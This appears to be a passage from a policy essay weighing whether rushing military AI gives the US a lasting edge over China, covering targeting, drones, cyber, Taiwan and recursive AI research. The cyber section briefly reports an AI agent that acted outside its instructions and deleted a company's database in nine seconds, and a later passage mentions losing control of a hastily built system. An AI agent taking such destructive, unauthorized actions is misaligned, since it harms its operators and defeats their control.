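Both readings are probably right about different things. The United States leads in software that helps headquarters find and choose targets, while China leads in the capacity to make cheap machines in enormous numbers. Nobody outside China knows how well the PLA's targeting software works.

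### The view that no lasting edge is available

In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argues that American military dominance through technology is ending. The United States led for decades in stealth and precision weapons, but he thinks it cannot gain a similar advantage in drones or AI, because anyone can build cheap drones without special technology and Chinese AI models are only a few months behind. He expects militaries to differ mainly in how well they use the technology everyone has. He cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle's finding that in land wars from 1956 to 1992, the two sides' technology was on average less than three years apart.

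Scharre still wants the Pentagon to move faster. He supports the January strategy's effort to cut red tape and wants officers to accept more failure. He thinks export controls and limits on copying could extend a three-month lead in models to about 18 months, which would give the armed forces time to reorganize. He calls this a small lead in a constant race. He also wants the military to work with outside evaluators to understand what its models get wrong.

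He seems right about drones and models. He may go too far in treating targeting systems the same way, because a Chinese staff that downloads an equally good model does not get the rest of Maven with it. The American lead in precision strike lasted for much the same reason. Some people also think the alarm about China is excessive. In *Who Will Win The Next War?* (2026), the Foreign Affairs issue that carried Scharre's essay, the retired admiral Dennis Blair dismisses China's military edge as a mirage.

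### Four uses compared

The value of a head start depends on how the AI is used. The table applies the useful-lead calculation to four uses, in months from the decision to field.

| Use | Effective use at scale | Rival copies it | Rival counters it | Useful lead | Cost of a bad failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and planning tools | 12 | 18 | Very hard | 6 | Low for paperwork, high for war plans |
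| Targeting support | 3, as an update to Maven | 36 or more | 12, in part | 9 | Very high |
| Autonomous drones | 24 | 12 | 12 | None | Low for one drone, high for a swarm |
| Cyber operations | 1 | 7 to 18 | Days for one flaw, much longer for the ability | 6 to 17 | High |

Most of these figures are judgements without direct evidence, and the targeting row in particular could easily be wrong by a year. The copying date for office tools and the lower figure for cyber assume that Chinese models are about six months behind, which measurements support. The date for drones follows from American production targets, and the upper figure for cyber comes from a forecast by an AI company's co-founder.

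**Office and planning tools.** The Pentagon has rolled these out quickly. CDAO reports that GenAI.mil, the department's collection of commercial models, has a million users, about a third of the staff. They have entered nearly 40 million prompts, or only about 40 each. In Fortune (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, says a report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time could take five with AI. This is useful, but it has little effect on the balance with China, which can do the same with its own models. Planning tools could matter more if they let a headquarters rewrite a campaign plan overnight, though a plausible plan with a hidden mistake could get many people killed.

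**Targeting support** is the most promising use of military AI for gaining a lead that lasts more than a few months. The Pentagon has spent nine years on Maven, so a better model can reach experienced staff quickly, while a rival has to build the whole system. But the enemy can weaken that lead with decoys, camouflage and jamming, without copying anything. This works better for a missile launcher, which can hide in a tunnel, than for a fleet of landing ships. Faster fielding can also help the rival. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which favours speed, warns that forcing offices to share data widely gives spies more places to steal it. Mistakes are also deadly and hard to notice, as the argument over the school in Minab shows.

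The United States starts behind in autonomous drones. Ukraine makes about four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000, according to Scharre (2026). The Pentagon has committed more than $1 billion to produce 340,000 by 2027, and the army wants at least a million by 2028. One manufacturer quoted by Steckler said that building drones in the United States costs 100 times as much because the rules limit Chinese parts. The software is also less advanced than its reputation suggests. In January 2026, the head of a Ukrainian company that makes drone guidance called the state of swarming "overstated".

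Drones are easy to copy, as the United States showed with LUCAS. They may also be getting harder to counter, since The Week's *A killer robot revolution* says rapid innovation makes affordable defences steadily more difficult to develop. If so, drones will stay useful for longer, but to both sides. China could probably outproduce the United States in drones well before American units had enough.

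In cyber operations, a few specialists can put a new model to work from a data centre, so even a lead of a few months is useful. Two American companies have kept their best hacking models from general release and given defenders early access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in April 2026 that equivalent abilities would be freely available within 12 to 18 months, and a force can use that time to repair its own networks. But failures could be serious, because an AI agent works fast and may act outside its instructions. Scharre reports that in April 2026 an agent deleted a company's whole database in nine seconds. An attacking agent that strayed into the network of a hospital or a third country could do much more harm.

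If lighter testing brought effective use forward by two months in the first three rows and the rival's dates did not move, the lead in office tools would grow from six months to eight, which would change little. There would still be no lead in drones, because their main problem is factories. The lead in targeting would grow from nine months to eleven. In cyber, lighter testing could save only one month. Haste would therefore add the most in targeting, where an undetected error would do the most harm. Hiring more testers would be a safer way to gain the same two months there.

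### A crisis over Taiwan

The strongest argument for haste is that war could come before the technology matures, so even a temporary advantage could matter. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said Xi Jinping had told the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, though this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. If war came in 2027, a system that matured in 2029 would be too late to help.

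The first few days might also determine whether an invasion succeeds. China would have to send its landing ships across more than 100 km of open water, and it could not replace them during the war. Software that helped American forces find somewhat more of those ships in the first week might decide the outcome, even if the Chinese learned to deceive it by the second. Even a modest chance of that might deter an attack. A military that waits for a lasting advantage could therefore lose a war that a brief advantage might have won.

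The United States also could not count on catching up after a war began. Steckler points out that it had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War. When it agreed in May 2023 to send F-16s to Ukraine, the first jets took until August 2024 to arrive, even though the pilots already knew how to fly and the war made delivery urgent. He concludes that what a force has built, tested and practised beforehand will matter far more than what it improvises.

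His conclusion supports both starting early and testing. Testing could show whether a system confuses friends with enemies, an error that would be especially dangerous in a war over Taiwan, where American, Japanese and Taiwanese aircraft would be flying close together under missile attack. Commanders might also refuse to use software they had never tried.

AI may not be the most urgent need either. The war with Iran used up roughly half of the American stock of Patriot missiles and 50% to 80% of the THAAD interceptors, according to Scharre, and replacing them will take years. In *The Arsenal of Democracy*, Freymann and Halem (2025) also want the United States to stabilize the balance with China quickly, but they argue that deterrence depends more on producing and deploying weapons at scale than on leading in any one technology.

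The Taiwan argument is therefore strongest for the few systems that can reach units in the Pacific within a year, do a job that matters in the first days of a war, and leave the old method available if they fail. The best candidate is probably Agent Network, another of the Pace-Setting Projects. CDAO says it is working on this with Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war over Taiwan, and plans to deploy the first targeting agents within the first year. If the command's staff ran the agents alongside their present methods, using known ships around Taiwan as practice targets, they could start at once and find many of the errors in peacetime. The argument is much weaker for drones that factories will deliver in 2028, or for an office tool that saves time on reports.

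### Could a lead become permanent?

Some people think a lead in AI that can do AI research would never end. They argue that the first country to have such AI can use many copies of it to build a better system, which then does the research even faster. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that this could lead quickly to superintelligence, and that a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.

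A short lead might become very valuable if AI research speeds up. Suppose two countries follow the same path and one is six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same six months make the leader 64 times as capable (2^6), and it could use that advantage to stop the other from catching up. This assumes that nothing slows the process, such as a chip shortage or the time experiments take, and that the follower cannot steal or copy the leader's work.

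Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions behind such a race are also reasons not to run it. If superintelligence would give its owner total military superiority, a rival would have good reason to sabotage the project or even attack before it was finished. The winner might also lose control of a system built in a hurry, or whoever controlled it might have too much power for democracy to survive. They conclude that both countries would do better to hold back if each could trust the other to do the same. That trust would be hard to establish, because inspectors would need some way to check what goes on inside a data centre.

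In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that dropping safety rules doesn't give a country a lasting lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so he argues that a country would permanently give up safety for an advantage that lasts months. This is a strong objection to claims about today's models. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who expects the old pattern to end once AI does the research, because data from before that change can't refute his prediction.

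Whoever is right, the argument is mostly about what companies develop in their data centres. Giving every platoon drone-spotting software does not bring automated AI research closer, and pictures of drones in sleet do not help with it. Under the 30-day rule, the military installs models that companies have already released, by which time the developers are working on the next ones. Military contracts do bring the companies some money, and cyber units could help protect the most advanced models from theft, but the United States could do both without putting untested weapons into service.
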